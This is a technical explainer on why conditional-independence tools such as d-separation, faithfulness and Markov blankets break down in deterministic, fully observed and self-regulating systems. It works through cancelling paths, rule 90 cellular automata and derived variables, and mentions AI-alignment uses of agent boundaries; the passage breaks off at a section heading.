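# Why conditional independence tools break down in deterministic and fully observed systems

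## Background: conditional independence, causal graphs and Markov blankets

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y doesn't change the probabilities of X. Researchers in causal inference use conditional independence to reconstruct causal graphs from observational data. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Researchers in theoretical biology and AI alignment use conditional independence to define the boundaries between systems. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes an inside and an outside conditionally independent, and some theorists identify the blanket with the boundary of the system inside it. Both uses depend on assumptions about how probabilities reflect causes, and these assumptions are weakest in systems that are deterministic, fully observed, settled or self-regulating.

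Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, want a formal boundary for two reasons. The first is to define an agent. A simulated world or a trained neural network consists of many unlabeled variables, and researchers might be able to use a statistical criterion to find the part that perceives and acts. The second is to define what it would mean to leave an agent alone. An instruction not to interfere with a person has a clear meaning only if changing the person's surroundings differs from reaching past the boundary to change the person. Karl Friston's free energy principle uses Markov blankets, and describes systems that have one as inferring the causes of what reaches them. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch also uses Markov blankets in his proposals about boundaries.

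### Conditional independence in numbers

In symbols, the condition is P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z) for every value of Z that can occur. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this by saying that Z screens off X from Y, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) still uses the phrase. A Markov blanket also screens off one set of variables from another.

Suppose Z is the result of a fair coin flip, and X and Y are two reports of it, each correct with probability 0.9, with independent errors. Without any other information, the probability that Y reads heads is 0.5. If X reads heads, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if the coin is known to have landed heads, the probability that Y reads heads is 0.9 whatever X reads. The reports are dependent, and Z screens them off from each other.

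Conditional mutual information measures how much dependence remains:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) ln [ P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) P(y | z)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. The quantity is never negative and is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. It is zero for the two reports given the coin, but their mutual information without conditioning on the coin is 0.222 nats. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, the quantity equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between what remains of X and Y after subtracting each one's best linear prediction based on Z.

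### Reading independences off a graph

Three variables in a row can form a chain (X → Z → Y), a fork (X ← Z → Y) or a collider (X → Z ← Y). *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that in both a chain and a fork, X and Y are dependent, and conditioning on Z removes the dependence. Conditional independence tests on observational data therefore cannot distinguish a chain from a fork, no matter how much data is available.

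Conditioning on a collider, a variable with two causes on the path, creates dependence rather than removing it. Let X and Y be independent with variance 1, and let Z = X + Y + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is zero, but given Z it is −0.5, equivalent to 0.144 nats of mutual information. The correlation is negative because a high Z with a low X suggests a high Y. Conditioning on an effect of Z also makes X and Y dependent, but more weakly.

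The rule of d-separation extends these cases to any directed acyclic graph, which is a graph of arrows where following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A path between two variables may follow arrows in either direction. A conditioning set blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

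Averin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a five-variable graph whose edges are A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D and D → E. Two paths join B and C. Conditioning on A blocks the fork B ← A → C, and the collider D already blocks B → D ← C, so A alone d-separates B from C. Adding E to the conditioning set opens the path through D, because E is a descendant of D, and B and C are no longer d-separated.

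### The causal Markov condition and faithfulness

D-separation is defined by the graph alone, and the causal Markov condition connects it to probabilities. Under this condition, every d-separation in the causal graph implies a conditional independence in the distribution. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two justifications for the condition. Judea Pearl derives it from a theorem that it holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it more as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables.

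The causal Markov condition fails when the variables are badly chosen, for example when they leave out a common cause or include exact functions of one another. Coarse measurement also breaks it, so a few summary variables may not form a boundary. Suppose Z is normally distributed with variance 1, and X and Y each equal Z plus independent noise of variance 1. X and Y then have a correlation of 0.5, which disappears after conditioning on Z. If an observer records only whether Z is above or below its mean, conditioning on that record still leaves a correlation of about 0.27.

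Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the distribution contains no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, data could hardly ever be evidence against an arrow, because a graph that joins every pair of variables has no d-separations and so satisfies the causal Markov condition for any distribution. The step from "Z screens off the inside from the outside" to "nothing passes from inside to outside except through Z" therefore needs faithfulness or some substitute.

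### Cancelling paths

The standard counterexample has three variables, with X acting on Y both directly and through M:

M = βX + noise

Y = αX + γM + noise

Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives Y = (α + βγ)X plus noise that does not depend on X. If α = −βγ, the direct effect of X on Y cancels the effect through M, so X and Y are independent even though X causes Y by both routes. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and α = −0.4, and with X and both noise terms Gaussian with variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is exactly zero, but given M it is about −0.30 (0.047 nats of conditional mutual information). Independence that disappears on conditioning is typical of a collider, and this distribution fits the false graph X → M ← Y perfectly. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) notes that no test of conditional independence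 can detect a violation of this three-variable kind. Its example, from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, is that birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis.

An experiment that varies only X would not reveal its direct influence on Y either, because the total effect of X on Y is zero. The direct influence appears only if the experiment also holds M fixed, in which case each unit increase in X lowers Y by 0.4.

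The same three arrows allow another coincidence, which is a worse problem when looking for boundaries. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) lists every marginal and conditional covariance of this model with all noise variances set to 1. The covariance of X and M given Y vanishes when β = αγ. With α = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, X and M have 0.074 nats of mutual information, and conditioning on Y reduces this to exactly zero. Y therefore appears statistically to screen off X from M, even though X acts on M directly.

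### The measure-zero defence

The usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences occupy zero volume in parameter space. The triples (α, β, γ) fill a three-dimensional space, and those with α = −βγ form only a surface in it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that the unfaithful parameter values of any linear Gaussian model have measure zero, and Christopher Meek proved the same for discrete variables in 1995. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call this argument perhaps the most powerful and most frequently used defence. They add that any prior with a density over the parameters gives the unfaithful distributions probability zero.

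*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends the idea beyond those two families. A Bayesian network is a graph together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. Among all Bayesian networks on a given graph, the faithful ones form a dense open set. This means that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful network faithful, and that a faithful network stays faithful under every sufficiently small change. The unfaithful networks are therefore nowhere dense, but this does not by itself make them improbable. Boeken and colleagues point out that a nowhere dense subset of the interval from 0 to 1 can have measure one half.

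The Gaussian theorem also assumes that all noise variances are strictly positive, so it does not apply to a system without noise.

Another objection is that the parameters of real causal systems may not be drawn at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the reals. A real number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, but people encounter rational numbers all the time because they don't usually get their numbers by random draws. Unfaithful systems can likewise be common if something pushes their parameters towards values at which causal paths cancel. Natural selection does this in organisms that must keep an internal state steady. In sea slugs that live in estuaries, for example, the salinity inside the muscle cells is independent of the water's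 salinity over a wide range, even though the water's salinity affects it by several routes. People also do this deliberately, and Weinberger reports Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover's reply that cancellation is probable where a policymaker tries to make two paths cancel.

Andersen's argument does not show how often balance occurs, and it does not apply to systems whose parameters have not been tuned. But it does apply to organisms and engineered controllers, which are tuned and are the systems in which people look for boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological principle, a reason to prefer a graph that implies an observed independence over one that merely permits it. On this modest reading, evidence about how a system came to be can still inform the choice of graph.

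### Near-cancellation in finite data

With finite data, near-cancellation can also look like independence. If α in the first example is −0.38 instead of −0.4, faithfulness holds and the correlation between X and Y is 0.018. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n samples, so it takes about 12,500 samples for an estimate of that size to reach two standard errors.

Zhang and Spirtes therefore defined a stricter assumption, λ-strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. The sets of arrow strengths that violate it have positive volume, and Uhler and colleagues studied how large that volume is. For a tree of p variables, they proved that the share of violations is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), which is 61% for ten variables and λ = 0.1. They also generated 10,000 random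 graphs for each setting, with arrow strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For graphs of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, the share of violations was nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, about 0.9 at λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 at λ = 0.001. By the rule of thumb for standard errors, a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a million samples.

Weak arrows account for some of the violations. When Uhler and colleagues excluded them, the share of violations fell greatly for trees, where only one path joins any two variables and so no effects can cancel. It changed little for dense graphs, where effects along many different paths can still cancel each other.

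Strong faithfulness also often fails in nonlinear models. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used small random neural networks as the causal mechanisms. With six variables and one neighbour each on average, only about half of the distributions were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% at λ = 0.1. They then fitted networks of the right kind to 90 datasets on five variables and compared every possible graph. The search found the correct graph, or one with the same independences, in 34 of the 90 cases with 2,500 samples and in 35 with 8,000.

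These percentages come from particular random draws, and a real system need not resemble a typical draw, which is the same weakness Andersen found in the measure-zero defence. They do show that a proof of measure zero offers little reassurance about data. When a test finds no significant dependence across a boundary, a small dependence may still exist.

Large blankets make this worse. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, observes that conditioning on a set of k binary variables splits the data into 2^k cells. A blanket of ten such variables gives 1,024 cells, so 10,000 samples leave an average of about ten per cell. A test with so little data will often miss a dependence between inside and outside, and the blanket will then appear to hold when it doesn't.

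### Markov blankets

In a causal graph, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, called co-parents. If the causal Markov condition holds, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph given its blanket. In the five-variable graph above, B's blanket is {A, C, D}, which leaves out E.

C belongs to B's Markov blanket although no arrow joins B and C. Suppose that B and C each equal A plus noise, and that D = B + C + noise, with every noise variance at 1. Given only A and D, the correlation between B and C is −0.5, and their conditional mutual information is 0.144 nats, as in the collider example. This kind of dependence remains if a boundary includes only the variables directly connected to a system and omits the other direct causes of the variables that system affects.

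The blanket of a group of variables consists of the parents, children and co-parents that lie outside the group. The pair {D, E} has the blanket {B, C}, with A outside. If A is the inside instead, the blanket is the same, and D and E are outside. Conditional independence is symmetric, so a blanket alone does not determine which side is the agent. Every variable and every group, however arbitrary, also has a blanket. Identifying agents by their blankets therefore requires some further condition.

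A Markov boundary is a minimal Markov blanket, meaning that it no longer screens off its target if any variable is removed. The graphical rule gives the Markov boundary under faithfulness, but the graph and the distribution can disagree when faithfulness fails. In the first cancelling example, X and Y are independent. If M is not measured, the Markov boundary of Y is therefore the empty set, but the causal graph over X and Y gives {X}.

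Search procedures can fail even when the Markov blanket is well defined. Marx and colleagues consider two fair coins, X and W, and a variable Z that records whether they differ, with occasional errors. If the error rate is 10%, the mutual information between any two of the three variables is zero, but the mutual information between X and W given Z is 0.368 nats. A procedure that builds the blanket of X by adding one dependent variable at a time therefore finds no candidate and returns an empty set. Marx and colleagues fix one such algorithm by having it also test pairs of candidates.

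### Three meanings of "equilibrium"

Much of the work on boundaries concerns systems that have settled down, and authors use "equilibrium" in several senses to describe them. At a fixed point, all the variables have stopped changing, like a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl. In a steady state, the probability distribution over states has stopped changing, but the system may keep moving between states. Some steady states also have detailed balance, which means that every transition is as frequent as its reverse.

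A particle moving around a ring of three positions can have a steady state without detailed balance. Suppose it moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and anticlockwise with probability 0.4 at each step. In the long run it spends a third of its time at each position, so its distribution is steady even though the particle never comes to rest. Moves from the first position to the second make up 0.2 of all steps, while moves from the second to the first make up about 0.133. Detailed balance fails because these frequencies differ, and the particle circulates clockwise on average. If both probabilities were 0.5, the long-run distribution would be the same and detailed balance would hold.

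Physicists use "thermodynamic equilibrium" only for detailed balance. Some papers on causal modelling use "equilibrium" to mean a fixed point. Beretta uses it for the long-run distributions of random processes, which are steady states. Andersen uses it for the condition that an organism maintains against disturbance, which need not be a fixed point, a steady state or a state of detailed balance.

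## Choosing the probability distribution, and what happens when everything is known

Conditional independence is a property of a probability distribution, and the equations of a deterministic system contain no probabilities. Anyone who finds a Markov blanket in such a system has therefore added a distribution, and the first thing to check about the boundary is where that distribution came from. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) define a "thing" by conditional independences and also ask what supplies the probability density that has them.

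### When every value is known

Suppose an observer knows the value of every variable. The distribution then gives probability 1 to a single state, so the entropy H of every variable, which measures uncertainty about it, is zero. Conditional mutual information can never exceed entropy:

I(X; Y | Z) ≤ H(X | Z) ≤ H(X) = 0

All the variables are therefore independent of one another, whatever the observer conditions on. Any subset of the variables is a Markov blanket for any division of the rest into inside and outside, and the only Markov boundary is the empty set. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski makes this point in a footnote to a post about agent boundaries.

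Critch's definition of a boundary in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world into an environment, an interior, and a boundary with a passive part (perceptions) and an active part (actions). Infiltration is the conditional mutual information between the present environment and the next state of the interior and active boundary, given the present interior and boundary. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure for information flowing outwards. Both depend on an initial distribution over world states. If that distribution puts all its weight on one state and the world is deterministic, every later state is also certain, so infiltration and exfiltration are zero for every division of the world, including one that assigns half of a person's brain to the environment.

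A Markov blanket describes a model before anyone fills in the observed values, so knowing every value does not invalidate it. For example, two noisy reports of the same coin flip are still dependent in the model after someone has read both. But a boundary test needs variation, and in a deterministic system all of the variation comes from the chosen distribution.

### Rule 90 with three starting distributions

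Rule 90 is a cellular automaton, here an endless row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's new value is the XOR of its two neighbours' old values, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After one step, cell 0 depends on initial cells −1 and 1, and cell 2 depends on initial cells 1 and 3. The causal graph is a fork, with initial cell 1 as a common cause of both.

If the start is known, cells 0 and 2 are trivially independent.

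If each initial cell is an independent fair coin flip, cell 0 after one step is independent of initial cell 1. Initial cell 1 determines whether cell 0 copies or reverses initial cell −1, and the result is a fair coin flip either way. All the cells at any one time are also independent of each other. *Statistical equilibrium in deterministic cellular automata* (Taati, 2015) proves this by counting predecessors for a closely related rule, in which each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its right-hand neighbour. Rule 90 is two interleaved copies of that rule, and the same count works for it directly. Any block of n cells has exactly four predecessors, each a block of n + 2 cells with probability 1/2^(n+2), so every block of n cells has probability 1/2^n.

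Now let each initial cell be 1 with probability 0.9, independently. After one step, a cell is 1 with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Cells 0 and 2 are both 1 if the initial cells −1, 1 and 3 are 0, 1, 0 (probability 0.009) or 1, 0, 1 (probability 0.081). The total probability is 0.09, whereas it would be 0.18² = 0.0324 if cells 0 and 2 were independent. Their mutual information is about 0.063 nats, and it falls to zero after conditioning on initial cell 1, as the fork implies.

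The mechanism is the same in all three cases. The fair-coin case violates faithfulness. A probability of exactly 0.5 is an obvious choice for a simulation, and rule 90 tends towards it in the long run, yet anyone relying on the measure-zero defence would dismiss it.

Mutual information can also be low because the variables themselves vary little. If the initial cells are 1 with probability 0.99, the mutual information between cells 0 and 2 after one step falls to 0.028 nats, but their correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.49. Mutual information as a share of one cell's entropy also rises, from 13% to 29%. A leak measured in nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the entropy of the variables on either side.

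Leakage from one step to the next can reveal a coupling that is invisible at a single time. Suppose we treat cells 0 to 4 as a system, with cell 0 as the only passive boundary cell. The boundary has a hole on the right, because cell 5 in the environment directly affects cell 4. Since the rule is deterministic, infiltration equals the uncertainty that remains about cell 4's next value given cells 0 to 4, which is the uncertainty about cell 5. In the first step this is 0.693 nats for fair-coin starts, 0.325 nats for starts with probability 0.9, and zero for a known start. Infiltration is therefore largest for fair-coin starts, even though they show no coupling at a single time. If cell 4 also belongs to the passive boundary, infiltration is zero under every starting distribution.

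### An ensemble of initial states

One way to introduce probabilities is to assign weights to many possible initial states. A boundary is then a blanket if, across those weighted states, knowing the inside adds no information about the outside once the boundary is known. Whether the blanket is a property of the system depends on whether the weights are also a property of the system.

Some philosophers argue, using what is called the method of arbitrary functions, that the dynamics can make the weights almost irrelevant. On a fast roulette wheel, tiny differences in the initial spin change the result from red to black, so almost any smooth distribution of spins gives black a probability of about one half. Jacob Rosenthal uses a related idea to define objective probability as the proportion of initial states that lead to an event, provided the proportion is about the same in every region of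 the state space that isn't too small. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, also bases physical probabilities on this method, though he argues that the arbitrary functions are of little philosophical use. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, starts from the initial beliefs that a reasonable person could hold, so the resulting chances depend partly on the system and partly on which beliefs count as reasonable.

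Rule 90 meets this kind of condition only in part. Suppose an observer knows the initial cells from −100 to 100 and treats the rest as fair coins. After more than 100 steps, cell 0 is exactly a fair coin, because its value always depends on the two outermost cells that could have reached it. Local knowledge washes out, but a bias shared by all the cells doesn't. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, gives the density of 1s after t steps from a start with density p:

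½ [1 − (1 − 2p)^(2^k)]

Here k is the number of 1s in t written in binary. With p = 0.9, the density after 1,023 steps differs from one half by less than 10⁻⁹⁹. At step 1,024, k drops from ten to one and the density is 0.18 again. The dependence also returns, but between different cells. Cells 0 and 2 are independent at this step, while cells 0 and 2,048 share an initial cell and have 0.063 nats of mutual information. Wolfram contrasts this with rule 22, another automaton in the same family, where a low initial density has no visible effect after a few steps. He attributes the randomness in rule 90 to its initial conditions and the randomness in rule 22 to the evolution itself. An analyst's choice of initial conditions therefore has a lasting effect in rule 90 that it may not have in rule 22.

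For the actual universe, the weights might come from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* presents Barry Loewer's argument that these weights should count as a law. The proposed law is a uniform measure over all initial states compatible with the past hypothesis, which holds that the universe began with very low entropy. If Loewer is right, a boundary relative to that measure is a feature of the world. But a simulated world or a trained network has no such law of its own, and the researcher chooses its initial states or inputs.

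*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) measures how much of a system's information about its environment helps the system keep existing. It lists the initial distribution as one of three choices that a scientist must make first, along with the timescale and the division into system and environment. In its example, food is in one of five places with equal probability, and an agent that starts in the middle knows which one. The agent has 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, of which about 1.37 matter for its survival over five steps. If the food were always in the same place, the same agent moving by the same rule would have zero bits.

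The paper suggests making the choices less subjective by picking the initial distribution, timescale and division that maximize such a measure. This would remove the scientist's discretion, but it would select the conditions in which a system looks most like an agent, which the system might never encounter.

### The long-run distribution

A second option is to let the system run and use its steady-state distribution. Friston and colleagues choose this option because a density over states generally changes with time, so a "thing" defined by the density at one moment might exist only for an instant. A blanket defined by the steady state describes the system's habitual behaviour and doesn't depend on any observer's ignorance. If the system has only one steady state, there is a good case that the boundary belongs to the system.

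Rule 90 has more than one steady state. Setting each cell by an independent fair coin flip gives one, and a row of zeros, which never changes, is another. Any mixture of the two is also steady. In an equal mixture, a cell is 1 with probability 0.25 and any two cells are both 1 with probability 0.125, so every pair has 0.051 nats of mutual information, however far apart the cells are. This dependence comes entirely from uncertainty about which of the two steady states the row is in, not from any influence between the cells. Taati excludes mixtures of this kind from his definition of a macroscopic state because they represent an ambiguous situation.

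Taati reports a theorem by Miyamoto and Lind that if rule 90 starts from biased coin flips, its distribution approaches that of fair coin flips, ignoring a negligible share of time steps. *Statistical Mechanics of Surjective Cellular Automata* (2013) notes that the distribution does not converge if those steps are included, as the steps that are powers of two show. The average over time does converge to fair coin flips. An analyst who waits for rule 90 to settle therefore usually ends up with the one bias at which the coupling between cells can't be detected from a single time step. Testing a steady state for a Markov blanket is a separate problem.

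Probabilities can also be frequencies within a single known state, which is how Taati interprets them. Suppose a row has a million known cells, with 90% 1s in no particular order. After one step, about 9% of the pairs two cells apart are both 1, well above the 3.24% that independence would give. This distribution still exists when every cell is known, but its variables now describe a cell at a randomly chosen place and the cell two places to its right, instead of cells 0 and 2. Frequencies can therefore support a claim about a boundary that recurs in many places or at many times, but they give no probabilities for one that occurs only once.

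As an alternative to a steady state, Friston and colleagues use a probability density over whole paths. They say that once the initial state is given, random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about the path. Without noise, only one path can follow from that state, so the full-knowledge argument applies again unless the initial state is also uncertain. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) also defines its blankets on paths, and classifies objects by the statistics of their boundaries' paths. Those statistics depend partly on how the environment responds to the object, so the classification is specific to an environment. Such a boundary may therefore be a property of the system and its surroundings together, even when it doesn't depend on any observer's beliefs.

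### Ignorance and coarse measurement

Probabilities can instead represent what an observer doesn't know. A boundary is then a blanket if an observer who knows its state can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. This is useful for prediction, but the boundary can change when the observer's knowledge does.

Learning more about a system can create a dependence between two variables or remove one, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Suppose an observer treats all the initial cells of rule 90 as fair coins. Cells 0 and 2 after one step are then independent. If the observer learns initial cells −1 and 3, each of the later cells determines initial cell 1 and hence the other later cell, so their mutual information rises to ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the observer also learns initial cell 1, the mutual information falls back to zero.

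Coarse measurement also weakens screening in rule 90. In the example with probability 0.9, conditioning on initial cell 1 screens off later cell 0 from later cell 2. Suppose an instrument records only the total of initial cells 0 and 1. A total of 0 or 2 reveals initial cell 1, but a total of 1, which has probability 0.18, leaves it equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two later cells then have 0.222 nats of mutual information. The average over all totals is 0.18 × 0.222 = 0.040 nats, nearly two thirds of the original dependence.

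Here the boundary depends on both the system and the instrument. That need not make it arbitrary, since people with the same instrument will find the same boundary. One could also avoid choosing a distribution by requiring independence under all distributions at once, but this needs a different definition of independence.

### Added noise

The last option is to add randomness to the dynamics. In the free energy principle, each state changes at a rate equal to a deterministic flow plus a random fluctuation. Friston and colleagues justify the fluctuation by separating slow variables from fast ones and treating the fast ones as memoryless noise. If the underlying world is deterministic, this noise is another kind of coarse description, and the boundary depends on the timescale that separates fast from slow.

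Adding noise can remove the need to choose a starting distribution. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) covers automata in which every configuration has at least one predecessor, a class that includes rule 90. If independent noise can change any cell to any value at every step, the influence of the starting distribution disappears exponentially fast, and the only steady state consists of independent, uniformly distributed cells. For example, suppose rule 90 starts from a density of 0.9 and noise flips each cell with probability 0.01 after every update. The density is then 0.31, 0.44 and 0.498 at steps 8, 16 and 32, whereas without noise it would be 0.18 at all three steps.

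With noise, the leak through a hole in a boundary also has a definite size. In the noisy steady state, the partition that omits cell 4 from the passive boundary has an infiltration of 0.637 nats per step, whatever the starting state, although cells at a single time are again independent. This leak is a property of the real system if the noise is physical, such as heat or component errors. If an analyst added the noise to make the test work, the result describes a modified system, and the analyst should check whether the boundary stays the same as the noise weakens.

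## Handling variables that are functions of other variables

Even with a well-chosen probability distribution, a boundary test can fail because some variables are exact functions of others. Such derived variables are common. Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, and a building's average temperature is a function of its rooms' temperatures. Any summary of a simulation or a neural network is a function of its detailed state, so a test that includes both contains derived variables.

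### Two screens for one variable

Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y = X mod 2. Z is a copy of Y, flipped with probability 0.1. The causal graph is the chain X → Y → Z.

X and Y each have 0.368 nats of mutual information with Z. Y screens off X from Z, as the chain X → Y → Z implies. If Y is 1, Z is 1 with probability 0.9 whether X is 1 or 3. But X also screens off Y from Z. If X is 3, Y must be 1, so learning Y doesn't change the probabilities for Z. No conditioning set can block the arrow from Y to Z, so the chain doesn't imply this second independence, and faithfulness fails.

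*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) uses a chain like this one to qualify the measure-zero defence. A deterministic variable's probability table contains only zeros and ones, and such variables are common in practice.

Adding a little noise restores faithfulness but doesn't make the graph much easier to find. If Y differs from X mod 2 with probability 0.001, the conditional mutual information between Y and Z given X is 0.0018 nats. Only the samples where Y and X mod 2 differ, about one in a thousand, help show which of them Z depends on.

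In the exact case, no causal graph on X, Y and Z has the same independences as the distribution. A faithful graph could not join X to Z, because they are independent given Y, and it could not join Y to Z, because they are independent given X. Z would then have no edges, and the graph would imply that Z is independent of X and Y, when in fact it depends on them. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) traces the conflict to the intersection axiom, which here means that if X ⟂ Z | Y and Y ⟂ Z | X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. D-separation always satisfies this axiom. A probability distribution satisfies it if every combination of values has positive probability, but here X = 0 never occurs with Y = 1.

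Z also has two Markov boundaries, {X} and {Y}, because Z is independent of each variable given the other and neither set can be made smaller. A variable's Markov boundaries can also differ in size. If a disease depends on weight and height only through body mass index, both {body mass index} and {weight, height} are Markov boundaries of the disease. A search that returns one of them does not show that it should be preferred to the other.

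The Markov boundary of Y is {X}, which leaves out Z, the only variable that Y affects. In general, if the variables that determine a derived variable are in the data, they screen it off from all other variables, including its effects.

### How the PC algorithm loses a variable

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard way to find a causal graph from conditional independence tests. It starts by joining every pair of variables, and deletes an edge whenever it finds a conditioning set that makes the pair independent. With perfect knowledge of the distribution, it would treat the example as follows:

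1. It joins X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning. The mutual information is 0.693 nats for X and Y and 0.368 nats for each of the other pairs, so all three edges stay.
3. It tests each pair given the third variable. X and Z are independent given Y, so it deletes their edge. Y and Z are independent given X, so it deletes that edge too. X and Y still have 0.325 nats given Z, so their edge stays.

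The resulting graph has an edge between X and Y and leaves Z unconnected. An analyst looking for boundaries would conclude that nothing passes between Z and the other two variables. This mistake is at least detectable, because the graph implies that Z is independent of X and Y, and the tests in step 2 already showed that it isn't.

The damage is greater when a function is reversible, meaning that its output and all but one of its inputs determine the remaining input. Any two of weight, height and body mass index determine the third, so PC disconnects all three from blood pressure even if blood pressure depends on body mass index.

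Casini and Baumgartner, in *Constitution and Causal Roles*, examine this problem in an amplifier with two transistors, whose total gain is the sum of the transistors' gains. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 10,000 observations of seven variables. When the total was an exact sum, an average of 16.4% of the edges PC returned were false, compared with 1.5% when they added noise to the sum. These figures treat the total gain as a summary with no causes or effects of its own. If it instead counts as a link between the amplifier's input and output, only 2.9% of the edges in the exact case are false. PC's error rate therefore depends partly on whether a total can be a cause in addition to its parts.

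These failures come from redundancy, since X and Y each carry all the available information about Z. They differ from the XOR failures in the background section, where a search can recover by testing variables in groups. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) extends that approach to larger groups. In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, deterministic relations violate all the relaxed versions of faithfulness that others have proposed for cases such as XOR.

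### Detecting exact functions

An analyst can look for derived variables before testing any boundary. For discrete variables, Y is a function of X if the conditional entropy H(Y | X) is zero. In the example, H(Y | X) is zero, while H(X | Y) is 0.693 nats because knowing Y still leaves two possible values of X. For continuous variables, Li and colleagues regress each variable on the others and check whether the residual variance is zero. They then search for the smallest sets of variables with an exact relation, such as {weight, height, body mass index}.

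The regression must be flexible enough to fit the function. In the example, a straight line fitted to X explains only 20% of the variance of Y, even though X determines Y completely. Li and colleagues therefore also offer a nonlinear version. For body mass index, a linear regression on the logarithms is enough, because log BMI equals log weight minus twice log height.

If a set of variables is so large that most combinations of its values occur at most once in the data, any other variable looks like an exact function of the set, even when it isn't. Rounding can hide a real function, because a body mass index recorded to one decimal place no longer exactly matches the one computed from the recorded weight and height. A practical test therefore needs a tolerance, and the analyst should check whether the result depends on it.

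### What the repairs assume

Suppose Z responds directly to whether X is odd, and not to Y. The causal graph is then the fork Y ← X → Z, but the joint distribution of X, Y and Z is the same as for the chain X → Y → Z. No method that uses only this distribution can tell the two graphs apart, so any method that chooses between them relies on a further assumption. Intervening might help, but defining an intervention on a derived variable is a separate problem.

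The simplest fix is to remove the derived variables. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) cites work in which Chen and Darwiche exclude some of them without changing which causal effects can be identified. This suits estimating effects, but it is less useful for asking whether an average forms a boundary, because the average is no longer in the model.

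Keeping only the summaries can instead change which variables are independent. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in climate data in which each variable is a grid of measurements, such as sea surface temperatures across the Pacific. Researchers often average each grid before looking for causes.

Suppose the weather affects the temperature of one room, and that room's temperature affects an occupant. The weather has variance 1, and the room and the occupant each add independent noise of variance 1. The weather and the occupant have 0.203 nats of mutual information, which falls to zero when the analyst conditions on the room's temperature. If the analyst conditions on the average of this room and an unrelated room whose temperature has variance 2, 0.091 nats remain. Ninad and colleagues recommend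 either treating each grid as a single variable with many components, or scoring how well the averages preserve the independences of the grids and refining the averages until the score is high enough.

#### D-separation

Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proposed D-separation, with a capital D, in 1990. It modifies d-separation by treating a variable as known if the conditioning set determines it. In the chain, conditioning on X also fixes Y, so D-separation correctly gives Y ⟂ Z | X as well as X ⟂ Z | Y.

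D-separation is incomplete because it uses which variables are functions of which others, but not what the functions are. In the fork Y ← X → Z, it cannot derive X ⟂ Z | Y, because that independence holds only if Z depends on X only through its parity, Y. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that D-separation does not cover the case of a list of numbers, their average and a noisy copy of the average. Under the definition given here it does, because the list determines the average. Li and colleagues likewise treat D-separation as capturing an independence that arises because the conditioning set determines one of the two variables.

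#### Changing the tests

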